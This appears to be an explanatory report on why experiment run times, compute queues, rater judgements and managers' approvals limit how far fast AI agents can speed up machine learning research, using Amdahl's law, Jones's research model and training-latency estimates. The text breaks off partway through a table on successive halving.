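# Serial bottlenecks in AI-driven research: experiment time, human feedback and the pace of progress

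## How a machine learning research cycle works and where it waits

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a training procedure sets a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model does well on examples. Theory gives only loose guidance on which procedure will work best, so the field advances mostly by experiment. Someone proposes a change, trains a model with it and checks whether the model got better. AI agents (language models that write code, run it and carry on over many steps towards a goal) now do a growing part of this work, and they reason and write much faster than people. But their speed doesn't shorten a training run or the wait for a busy colleague's answer. How much agents can speed up AI research depends on how much of the research consists of such waits, and on how far the waits can be shortened or avoided.

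The research cycle is the natural unit for studying serial bottlenecks. Each cycle consists of proposing an experiment, implementing it, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next.

### One round of one project

In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher at an AI company notices that its chat assistant pads its answers. The company trains the assistant partly by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, a separate model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. She suspects that the scoring model gives longer answers higher scores and proposes subtracting a small penalty from the score for every extra word.

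The penalty takes a few lines of code. Settings, logging and a tiny trial run take longer, mostly because the trial run crashes and she has to find out why. She then submits the job to a scheduler, the program that shares out the company's chips, and the job waits behind other teams' jobs. Once it starts, it runs for a day or more. Training consists of many small updates that must run in order, because each one starts from the model that the previous one produced.

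Automatic tests of mathematics and coding follow. These tests don't measure whether people prefer the shorter answers, so the company shows paid raters old and new answers side by side and asks them to choose. The ratings come back the next day. The raters prefer the new answers, but the coding score has dropped, and she guesses that the penalty is cutting the model's reasoning short on programming problems. Her team lead, who has to decide whether the idea deserves a larger run, replies in the evening that she should exempt code from the penalty and try again at the same size. The cycle then starts again with that change as the next idea.

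| Step | What it mostly consists of | Would faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and plan | Thinking | Yes |
| Code and debugging | Thinking, with short test runs | Mostly |
| Queue for chips | Waiting for machines that other jobs occupy | No |
| Training run | Machine time | No |
| Automatic tests | Machine time | No |
| Side-by-side ratings | Waiting for people | No |
| Interpreting the results | Thinking | Yes |
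| Decision on what to do next | Waiting for a person | No |

The last column covers only speed. A researcher with better judgement might also have saved time by picking a smaller run that answered the same question, or by seeing the trouble with the code in advance.

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in the field. Most or all of them described work at each stage of this loop. They also described smaller loops within it, in which a bug or an odd result partway through an implementation leads them to guess at a cause, devise a test and run it. One participant estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. The "coding" row of the table therefore includes short waits for machines.

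The participants largely agreed on where their time went. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses mattered enormously, though their descriptions suggest that it takes little dedicated time. All eight called engineering and debugging time-consuming. Their accounts of running experiments differed with the size of their work. People with small experiments barely mentioned it as a task, while a participant who worked at large scale described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs and consulting the scheduler's documentation to submit them. These are eight people's recollections, not time logs, and Owen proposes measuring the hours as the next step. But the difference by size looks solid, because it also appears in a separate set of interviews, discussed below.

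### Waiting time and throughput

Suppose a baker wants to improve a bread recipe, and a loaf takes four hours from flour to tasting. With one oven she can try one recipe every four hours. With ten ovens and some help she can try ten at once, each with a different amount of salt. Her throughput, the number of loaves finished per day, rises tenfold, but each loaf still takes four hours. If she wants to taste the first loaf before changing the flour, and the second before changing the baking time, the three loaves take twelve hours however many ovens she owns, because each recipe depends on the result of the one before.

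The salt trials are parallel work. The tastings are serial steps, which cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Waiting time is the part of the four hours when the baker can do nothing useful for this recipe. She might bake rolls for another customer meanwhile, which raises the bakery's output but doesn't get her to the better loaf any sooner.

Researchers do the same when they keep several projects going. This is sensible, but it makes waiting easy to overlook, because a researcher can be busy all week while each of her projects sits idle for most of it. Not all machine time is waiting time, however. Owen's participants described watching training runs for faults in the chip cluster and reading logs to see whether learning was on course. An agent working around the clock could monitor runs more closely than a person and stop a failing one early.

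Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total, while the supply of chips kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers expected faster and better experiment design, coding and analysis, but most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. They guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it had recently been. Five people drawn from the interviewers' own professional contacts can't settle the figure, and they stressed how unsure they were. Still, even the highest guess is far below 900, which implies that most of the extra thinking would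 not speed up progress.

The researchers' answers conflate two problems with different remedies. "Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that there is too little throughput to run all the planned experiments, or that each run takes too long. One researcher said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, which more chips would relieve. But doubling a company's chips doesn't shorten a single run if the extra chips go to other jobs.

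The researchers told Forethought that most of the time in a small experiment goes into writing the code, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments have usually been debugged at smaller sizes first, so the remaining time is mostly the run itself. A research programme that relies on small experiments would therefore gain much more from fast agents than one that depends on large runs. Researchers can't choose freely between the two, because some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones. One interviewee's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-2 although it works for GPT-4. A contributor to the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* wrote that "a complex process can be bottlenecked by its slowest step". Amdahl's law gives the maximum overall speed-up based on the share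 of time that stays slow.

### Two things called human feedback

The project above waited for people twice, and researchers would call both waits "human feedback". They have little in common.

The raters supplied human judgements, meaning ratings, preferences or behaviour used as data to train or evaluate a model. The company wants to know what people in general prefer, so it hardly matters which rater answers which question, and a thousand raters can work at once. The company can also collect judgements ahead of time and reuse them. The scoring model in the example came about this way, since companies typically train such models on people's past choices between answers. In the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", "human feedback" means judgements of this kind.

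The team lead supplied human direction and review, which means an answer, choice, check or approval that the work needs before it can continue. It has to come from him or from someone with his knowledge and authority. He couldn't have given it in advance, because the question did not exist until the results came in. Adding more team leads would not make this step faster and might well make it slower.

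A program that predicts ratings accurately can replace many of the raters, because a rating is a measurement and a good estimate is often enough. An agent can also save an evening of waiting if it correctly guesses that the team lead would say "exempt code and try again". But if the company wants a person to answer for the spending, the agent still needs his approval for an expensive run, however accurately it can predict his reply.

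Review also takes the reviewer's time, and how much depends on how far they trust the work. All four of Owen's participants who brought up reliability said that people would have to inspect an unreliable system's output, and that slow inspection could cancel the benefit of automation. Two said that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand the results and think of the next hypothesis. One of them thought that when the work is new, writing the code oneself and keeping track of every decision is part of doing the research well. If that is right, handing the coding to an agent moves some of the work into the review step rather than removing it.

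### Millions of years of work, and a person to steer it

The contrast between fast AI workers and slow surroundings dates back at least to the months after GPT-4's release. In June 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which extrapolated existing trends to a hypothetical 2030 language model he called GPT2030.

He first compared the models' speed with that of human thought, which he took to be 380 words per minute. In early April 2023, he measured GPT-4 at 370 words per minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,200. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. He said he was very uncertain about it, because larger models run more slowly while better hardware and software speed them up.

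The number of copies follows from the computation used in training, which is enough to run the finished model for a very long time. Steinhardt calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3, the 2020 model, could produce about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. For GPT2030, he assumed a training run about 33,000 times larger, allowed for a coming shortage of training text, and estimated 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If 1.8 million copies each work at five times human speed, they can do that much thinking in 2.4 months. This assumes that the company can run a whole training run's worth of computation in 2.4 months. If training took 1.2 years, the upper limit he uses elsewhere in the forecast, the same hardware would need about 1.2 years for this work too.

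A company can also run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. Steinhardt estimated that spreading each copy over more chips could make it *k*² times faster, with a *k*-fold loss of total throughput. With *k* = 5, the model would go from 5 to 125 times human speed, and each fast copy would replace 125 slower ones. Each fast copy would do a year's work in three days. Steinhardt originally gave the number of fast copies as 360,000, but he corrected the error after Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, spotted it. The stated trade-off gives 14,400 copies, which is still a very large workforce. A company can therefore use more chips to speed up a model's thinking, but not to get a faster reply from a team lead.

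Steinhardt listed three obstacles to research going a hundred times faster: the model's uneven skills, the time and cost of experiments, and autonomy, which he named as a main bottleneck. Models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand words of reasoning. His "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would manage several days of human-equivalent work before someone had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, it would need a person every several hours. At 125 times, it would finish three eight-hour days of work in under twelve minutes. A faster agent therefore spends a larger share of each cycle waiting for its supervisor. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, he expected the system to outcompete most professionals. In machine learning, he expected it to run experiments and write them up on its own, while graduate students and research scientists gave direction and judged the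 results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, asked in the comments where the guess of several days came from and offered a different one. He predicted that by the time a model could reliably work for one subjective day across many kinds of task, what it had learned would carry over to longer stretches, and it would move very quickly to weeks, months, years and then no limit at all. Another commenter doubted that the learning would carry over. He thought the model would need to check in after three days because it no longer knows what the human currently wants. He compared it to an employee who could easily keep working but whose understanding of the larger project goes out of date within days, so the manager's check-ins set the pace.

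The two of them disagree about what the check-in is for. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument if it exists because the agent gets stuck or makes mistakes, since more capable agents will need it less. But a more capable agent will need it just as much if the reason is that the manager's wishes change, or that he only finds out what he wants when he sees results. Both reasons apply to the padded-answers project. A good agent could have thought of exempting code without being told, but how much computation the idea deserved depended on what else the company wanted to run that week.

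Experiments got less attention than oversight in that thread. One commenter pictured AI systems designing many experiments, running them in parallel and using the results to make the next round need fewer resources, which addresses throughput. Serial limits came up a year later, in response to *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (rosehadshar, 2024). In that post, Rose Hadshar calculated that the 2.4-month feat would otherwise take around 40 million people, more than all the software engineers in the world. Davidson replied that past a certain point learning might depend on serial thinking time, where more copies don't help, and that real-world experiments might not get much faster straight away. Hadshar asked for examples of fields where serial thinking would be the limit, since she had heard the claim made about some mathematics problems but still found it vague. Nobody in either discussion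 raised the possibility of predicting an experiment's result without running it, or of simulating the person whose feedback the model needs.

In 2023 and 2024, all this was still hypothetical, a scenario for the end of the decade. Only two of the eight people Owen interviewed expected agents to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years. Now, two years after he published, agents write much of the code at the leading AI companies. Those he interviewed had called coding and debugging time-consuming. As these steps get shorter, waiting for the queue, the training run, the raters and the team lead's reply takes up a larger share of the cycle.

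## How much a delay limits the speed of the whole

A short calculation from the computer design of the 1960s shows how far these waits limit the speed of a whole project.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and faster thinking affects a share *f* of it. If that share goes *S* times faster, it takes *f*/*S* instead of *f*. The rest, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*, and therefore

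speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

The speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *f*) however large *S* becomes. The ceiling is 2 if thinking takes half of the time, 10 if it takes 90% and 100 if it takes 99%. Small disagreements about *f* therefore lead to large disagreements about the speed-up. The guesses in Forethought's interviews ranged from 2 to 20 times. If waiting were the only limit, these would be the ceilings for processes that wait 50% and 5% of the time.

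The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who was arguing against machines built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs did housekeeping on the data, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but probably not cut it to a third of its size. A sequential share of 20% caps the speedup at 5 times, and a share of about 13% caps it at 7.5 times, which explains his limit of "five to seven times". He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. His paper has no equations, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) sets out the formula, mostly to show how people misuse it.

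### A project as a chain of cycles

A second formula shows which delays matter in research. It is only an illustration, not a published model:

*T* = *N*(*t* + *q*·*e* + *h*·*w*)

*T* is the length of the project and *N* is the number of research cycles that must run one after another. In each cycle the researcher spends time *t* thinking, which here includes writing code. A share *q* of the cycles needs an experiment, which takes time *e*, including the queue for chips. A share *h* of the cycles needs a person other than the researcher, and the wait for that person is *w*.

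Suppose a project has ten cycles, and each needs four days of thinking, a four-day experiment and a two-day wait for a person (*q* = *h* = 1). The project takes 10 × (4 + 4 + 2) = 100 days. If an agent that thinks 50 times faster replaces the researcher, thinking takes 0.08 days per cycle and the project takes 60.8 days, 60 of them spent waiting. The speed-up is 1.64, which matches Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.4 and *S* = 50. Even infinitely fast thinking would only raise it to 1.67.

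None of these inputs is measured; a later section replaces them with measured values. But the example still shows why a test of an agent's research skill can't by itself predict how much faster research will go, since most such tests measure something close to *t*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that benchmarks of research engineering leave out the ambiguity of real goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

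The other terms are where the remaining time is. The table keeps the 50-fold faster thinking and halves one of them at a time.

| Change, on top of faster thinking | Term | Days | Speed-up over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.8 | 1.64 |
| Runs take half as long | *e* = 2 | 40.8 | 2.45 |
| The agent predicts half of the results instead of running the experiment | *q* = 0.5 | 40.8 | 2.45 |
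| Only half of the cycles need a person | *h* = 0.5 | 50.8 | 1.97 |
| People respond twice as fast | *w* = 1 | 50.8 | 1.97 |
| Better experiments halve the number of cycles | *N* = 5 | 30.4 | 3.29 |
| All five changes | | 7.9 | 12.7 |

Simulated human judgements can lower either *h* or *w*. A program that predicts ratings lowers *h* if the cycle needed a person only for those ratings. If the cycle also needs a team lead's approval, the program only shortens *w*. Parallel work speeds up a single project when experiments that would have come one after another can go into the same round, which lowers *N*. Otherwise it raises throughput without changing *T*.

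Faster thinking also becomes more valuable as the waits shrink. With all five changes but thinking at human speed, the project would take 27.5 days. Making the thinking 50 times faster would cut that to 7.9 days, a speed-up of 3.5 times, compared with only 1.64 times before the changes. Because shorter waits and faster agents each make the other more useful, their values shouldn't be estimated separately and added up.

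### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

Both formulas describe one project from start to finish. Waiting on one project doesn't reduce total throughput if the agent works on others in the meantime. In the example, the agent is busy for 0.08 days of each 6.08-day cycle, so it could in principle keep 76 such projects going if the company had enough chips and reviewers.

This was Gustafson's complaint about the use of Amdahl's law in computing. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had a machine with 1,024 processors and three applications in which serial work took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. The formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the laboratory reported 1,016 to 1,021. The researchers had made the problems larger as the machine grew, adding detail to each simulation, rather than solving the same problem a thousand times faster. The serial part had stayed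 about the same size. Gustafson thought this was how people use a bigger computer, and he was probably right. But scaling up in this way helps AI research only as far as finishing more projects can make up for each one still taking two months, which it can't do when one project needs the result of another.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but better thinking can reduce the work needed. This became the main point of dispute over *AI 2027*, a forecast in which increasingly capable AI systems speed up AI research by factors of 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) objected that such factors require nearly every detail of the research process to speed up. The forecasters had anticipated the objection. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, the law allows at most a doubling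 of overall speed. But an AI that chose much better experiments could exceed that limit, because the research would need fewer of them. In the formula for *T*, halving *N* doubles whatever speed-up the other terms allow.

Newman replied that AI research isn't a product of two factors, because it includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, safety testing and other work. He expected AI to become skilled at choosing experiments later than at implementing them. In the comments he imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little better than people at the other ten, which make up at least 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. He allowed that excellent choices of experiments could partly compensate.

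One commenter objected that this argument doesn't apply to the larger factors in *AI 2027*, which belong to systems that by definition beat the best human researchers at everything, so no hard-to-automate activities are left. He gave the example of pure mathematics, assuming that it needs no computing experiments. He expected a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, to make progress more than 1,000 times faster. In this example *q* and *h* are zero, and only thinking time is left. An argument from bottlenecks in AI research therefore has to be about compute, and it has to show that better researchers can't get around the shortage. He guessed that much better judgement and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times as useful.

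In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misread parts of the model, especially what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. He still found the very high factors hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong. The commenter seems right about where the disagreement lies. But the large factors may still be wrong, because "100 times as useful" is an extrapolation from differences between human researchers, and *N* can't fall below the number of results that actually depend on one another.

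The mix of tasks also changes once AI speeds some of them up, so Amdahl's *f* has to describe the work as it was before the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes over 800 fixes that its AI model Claude made in one month, which reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this among work that would not otherwise have happened, so no project finished four years sooner. A company that timed its current tasks with and without AI would count such work and overestimate the speed-up. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its staff survey by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. The median answer among 130 employees was about four times as much output, and the company believes that the true gain was somewhat lower.

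The change in the mix can also make the law's estimate of the speedup too low. If small checks take almost no time, an agent can run dozens of them before a long training run and find that some long runs are unnecessary. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which this report later applies to chips and researchers.

The terms of the formula also affect each other. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company, citing Amdahl's law, reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. If code has to queue for review as a result, a smaller *t* has produced a larger *w*. If the extra code in the example tripled the wait for a person from two days to six, the project would take 100.8 days, and the 50-fold faster agent would save no time.

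*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a reason why *h* might not fall to zero either. In its model, AI takes over the routine work but the novel part of a task still needs human effort, so the novel share acts as Amdahl's serial fraction. That would severely limit research, since novelty is much of its purpose. But the model assumes that AI can't handle the novel part, and whether that will stay true is disputed.

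### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law doesn't account for budgets. If AI makes some tasks cheap, a laboratory can spend the savings on the tasks that still slow it down. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this reallocation in a model of how AI affects the rate of progress per dollar spent on research.

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. Machines, including AI, perform a share γ of them and people perform the rest. The rate of progress depends on an average of the output of all the tasks, and a number θ sets the type of average. When θ = 1, it is the ordinary average, so high output on one task makes up for low output on another. As θ falls, the tasks with the lowest output count for more, until at minus infinity only the lowest matters. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, the harmonic average. In *AI in Research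 & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) explained its effect using a research problem with two equally important halves. If researchers' productivity stays at 1 on the first half and becomes infinite on the second, the harmonic average is 2.

Suppose that machines take a share *s* of the research budget and become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. With the budget always divided in the best way, progress speeds up by

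1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/λᵇ]^(1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

This is Amdahl's formula with budget shares in place of time shares and an extra exponent *b*. When θ is −1, *b* is one half. As θ goes to minus infinity, *b* goes to 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Jones equates the law with θ = −1, which is correct if the resources for each task stay fixed, but in his formula they can move between tasks.

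Jones takes *s* to be about a third, based on statistics on research spending. With infinitely productive machines, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of 1.5, while Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives 2.25. The extra factor of 1.5 comes from spending the machines' third of the budget on people instead. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest require microscopes, buildings and the like, Jones's formula gives 1.44.

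AI can also take over tasks from people. If people keep a share ρ of the tasks they used to do, the formula becomes

1 / [ρ(1 − *s*) + *g*·*s*/λᵇ]^(1/*b*)

where *g* = (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ is the factor by which the machines' share of tasks has grown. With the same budget share, θ = −1 and infinitely productive AI, taking over a quarter of the human tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, and taking over 90% makes it 225 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over about half of them, however good it is at the tasks it does. If it takes over 80%, a tenfold gain in its productivity is enough. In this model, then, breadth matters more than brilliance at a few things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the same two quantities, the share of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them, and assumes that some tasks always remain for people. But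 it covers only thinking, so experiments don't hold anything up in it.

The results depend heavily on θ, for which the evidence is indirect. Jones relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ across hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about −1 for the median field. That study looked at how the abilities of people in a team combine, not at what happens when machines improve. Jones also points to his own experience. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it can't distinguish a θ of −1 from one of −3.

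It is also unclear which of Jones's examples machine learning resembles. He expects enormous gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments are a large part of it, as in drug development. Machine learning research produces software, but researchers find out what works by running experiments.

The treatment of the budget matters even more for waiting time. The 225-fold speed-up is 15 times 15. One factor of 15 arises because the automated tasks no longer cause delays, and the other because each remaining task gets 15 times as much money. More money can buy more hours of human work and more chips for experiments, so the second factor may be realistic for throughput. But 15 times the money may not speed up a training run whose updates must happen in order, or a decision that only one person can make, so Amdahl's law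 is the better guide for those steps.

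## Why experiments take time and how a single run can be shortened

The worked example above allowed four days for each experiment. Some of that time is unavoidable, because the updates in a training run have to happen one after another. The unavoidable part ranges from hours to weeks depending on the kind of training, which also affects how much adding chips helps.

### The minimum duration of a training run

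Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each update, the chips process a batch of tokens, measure how badly the model predicted them (the loss) and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss. The updates can't overlap, so a run takes at least the time needed for one batch multiplied by the number of batches, as Epoch AI explains in an analysis of whether training runs can keep growing until 2030.

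Each batch also takes a minimum time to process, because each layer of a model needs the output of the one before. Within a layer, the chips carry out large multiplications and exchange the results after each one. For a server with eight chips, Epoch AI estimates a delay of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication and 9.2 per exchange. A layer needs four multiplications, and each batch passes through it twice, so the minimum is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds per layer. In a huge cluster, where servers have to exchange results with each other, the minimum rises to about 400 microseconds per layer.

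These delays barely matter today. Suppose a model with 100 layers trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, the rumoured batch size of GPT-4. The run has 250,000 updates. At 400 microseconds per layer, each update takes at least 0.04 seconds and the whole run at least 2.8 hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train on 16,000 chips. Doing the same calculation in 2.8 hours would have required at least ten million chips, so the run was limited by the number of chips rather than by the need to do steps in order.

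The delays become a limit only for much larger runs. Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall" and estimates it at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² calculations, at least 15 times the largest training run it expects to be feasible by 2030. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put the limit for a three-month run at about 10³¹, with chips starting to lose efficiency beyond 10²⁸. Research experiments are usually far smaller than the final run, so the latency wall doesn't slow them down. A company could finish most of them sooner by moving chips from other jobs.

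### Larger batches and their limit

Spreading a run over more chips usually means larger batches, since each chip needs enough tokens to work on. This shortens the run only if larger batches mean fewer updates. A batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch gives a more precise one. At some point extra precision is of little use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for the improvement from one update with batch size *b*:

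Δ*L* = Δ*L*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *b*ₙ/*b*)

Δ*L*ₘₐₓ is the improvement with an infinitely large batch, and *b*ₙ, the noise scale, measures how much the estimates vary. If *b*ₙ stays constant, the number of updates is proportional to 1 + *b*ₙ/*b*. A run that would need 10,000 updates with perfect estimates needs 110,000 with batches a tenth of the noise scale and 20,000 with batches equal to it. Batches ten times the noise scale reduce the number to 11,000, but the run then uses 5.5 times as much data and computation as with batches equal to the noise scale.

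The critical batch size is the size beyond which larger batches are no longer worthwhile. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) define it as the largest batch at which the number of updates is at most 20% higher than if it had fallen in exact proportion to the increase in batch size. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. When data and model grew together, it rose roughly with the square root of their size (an exponent of 0.47). At that rate, training on ten times as much data takes only about 3.4 times as many successive updates. Longer runs can therefore use more chips efficiently, if the trend holds for models much larger than those tested.

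A larger batch can also change an experiment's result. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared five optimizers, the procedures that turn a batch into an update, and retuned each one at every batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens but came third at two million. A team that enlarges its batches to get an answer sooner may therefore pick the wrong optimizer for the final run.

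### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from them, and it writes each attempt one token at a time. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens per second, the attempt takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If every update needs fresh attempts by the newly updated model, 1,000 updates take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, no matter how many chips run in parallel. Each update takes 25,000 times as long as the 0.04-second minimum in the earlier example.

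Real runs take about this long. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, trained a model on programming tasks with 32 chips, using about a thousand attempts per update and a limit of 131,072 tokens per attempt. The eleven updates they timed took an average of 22.4 minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take 15.6 days. Their figures imply that, while writing, the model produced about 37 tokens per second in each attempt. About a third of the attempts in progress were between turns, waiting for a command such as a test to finish.

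A company can speed up each attempt by running fewer at once. When Yao and He replayed recorded attempts, running 26 at once on each chip produced 1,091 tokens per second per chip, or 42 per attempt. Running seven at once produced only 715 per chip, but 102 per attempt. Each attempt ran 2.4 times as fast, while total throughput fell by a factor of 1.5. This is close to Steinhardt's guess that reducing throughput by a factor of *k* allows a *k*²-fold speed-up. Most training systems aim for high throughput, which makes each attempt slower. *VSearcher* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, limited each attempt to two and a half hours because heavy parallel use slowed them down.

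The slowest attempts hold up the rest. *Heddle* (2026) found that the longest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. In *Seer* (2025), the time when only the longest attempts were still running could take up nearly half of the generation time. *WAR* (2026) points out that adding workers doesn't solve this, because the next training stage can't start until the last attempt has finished.

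Attempts are also getting longer. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to build whole software projects, in attempts that last hours and process around a million tokens. The agent's score on a test of such projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in just 48 updates. But if each update had to wait three hours for its attempts to finish, the 48 updates would take six days.

Long attempts also yield little information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an attempt of over a million tokens that ends in a pass or fail gives the model less than one bit to learn from. This mostly raises the cost, since a thousand attempts can run in parallel and supply a thousand results for the same update. It adds to the waiting time only if the model also needs more updates because it learns so little from each attempt.

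### Queues, evaluation and repeat runs

An experiment's duration includes the time it spends in a queue before it runs. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive at random and a cluster handles one at a time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average run, where *u* is the share of time the cluster is busy. The average wait is therefore one run's length when the cluster is busy half of the time, and nine when it is busy 90% of the time. Real clusters run many jobs at once and have shorter queues, but there is still a trade-off between keeping expensive chips busy and starting new jobs promptly.

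Evaluation after the run also takes time. An agent that works for hours on a training task needs about as long for a similar test task. Sometimes no suitable test exists, and Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) describe building new tests as a separate bottleneck in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They try to estimate scores in advance from a description of the test, a form of outcome prediction.

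A single result may also be a fluke. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs with different random starting values and data orders. For some datasets, the scores of otherwise identical billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. With a standard deviation of two points, a comparison of two methods with one run each has a standard error of 2.8 points. Reducing that to one point takes eight runs of each method. The sixteen runs can happen at the same time if there are enough chips, but otherwise they lengthen the queue.

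### Running the same experiment faster

A reinforcement learning run can avoid much of the waiting if it can train on attempts by slightly older versions of the model. Some chips then keep generating attempts while others train. In the 11.6-day example, if attempts can be up to ten updates old, ten updates can happen in the time of one attempt, and the minimum run time falls to about 1.2 days. This needs many more chips, since up to ten times as many attempts are in progress at once.

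The drawback is that the model learns from behaviour it may no longer show. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that attempts become outdated because long ones span several updates and finished ones wait in a pool before training uses them. *DARTS* (2026) reports that old attempts can make training unstable and worsen the model. Many practitioners still prefer to wait for fresh ones, according to *Seer*. *DORA* (2026) describes two other methods. Developers can start more attempts than they need and drop the unfinished ones, but this discards the longest attempts, which may be on the hardest problems. Or they can pause long attempts at each update and let the new model continue them, but then a single attempt can contain text from several versions of the model.

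Better software can shorten a run without changing what the model learns from. Wang and colleagues moved idle chips between generating attempts and training, which made their runs 1.21 to 1.85 times as fast as a standard system in which all chips switch tasks together. Yao and He raised training throughput from about 395 to 4,438 tokens per second per chip, although the two figures come from different configurations. They found that the chips were sometimes only 7–8% busy because the program kept copying intermediate results to the server's main memory. Leaving most of these results on the chips made training 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast. Finding such faults takes reasoning and coding, so fast agents could shorten experiments by doing this work.

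To shorten a run substantially, developers have to speed up its slowest part. In *Laminar* (2025), generating attempts took up to 83.1% of the total time. Even if training took no time at all, such a run would be only 1.2 times as fast. Developers can speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast predictor proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Yao and He got 2.55 tokens per step of the large model with this method. They didn't train the predictor along with the model, so its guesses may get worse over a long run as the model changes.

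Some savings lower the cost of a run much more than they shorten it. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that an extra 19 seconds in each attempt's software environment adds up to thousands of worker-hours over a large training run. Because the attempts run in parallel, the same delay adds only about five hours of waiting over 1,000 successive updates.

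Faster chips shorten almost any run, though a research team can't do much to get them sooner. Epoch AI also lists larger servers and more direct connections between them as ways to reduce the delay per layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to allow runs at most a hundred times larger in the same time. To go beyond that, researchers would have to find ways to use larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers.

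### Stopping weak runs early

A team that compares many options doesn't have to finish every run. In successive halving, it starts all of them, stops the worse half after a short time, lets the rest continue to twice that running time, and repeats this until one is left. Suppose the team wants to compare 16 settings, a full run takes 16 days, and it has enough chips for four runs at a time.

| Round | Runs | Each continues | Days of running, all runs together | Days on the calendar |
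|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | from the start to day 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | from day 1 to day 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | from day 2 to day 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | from day 4 to day 8 | 8 | 4 |
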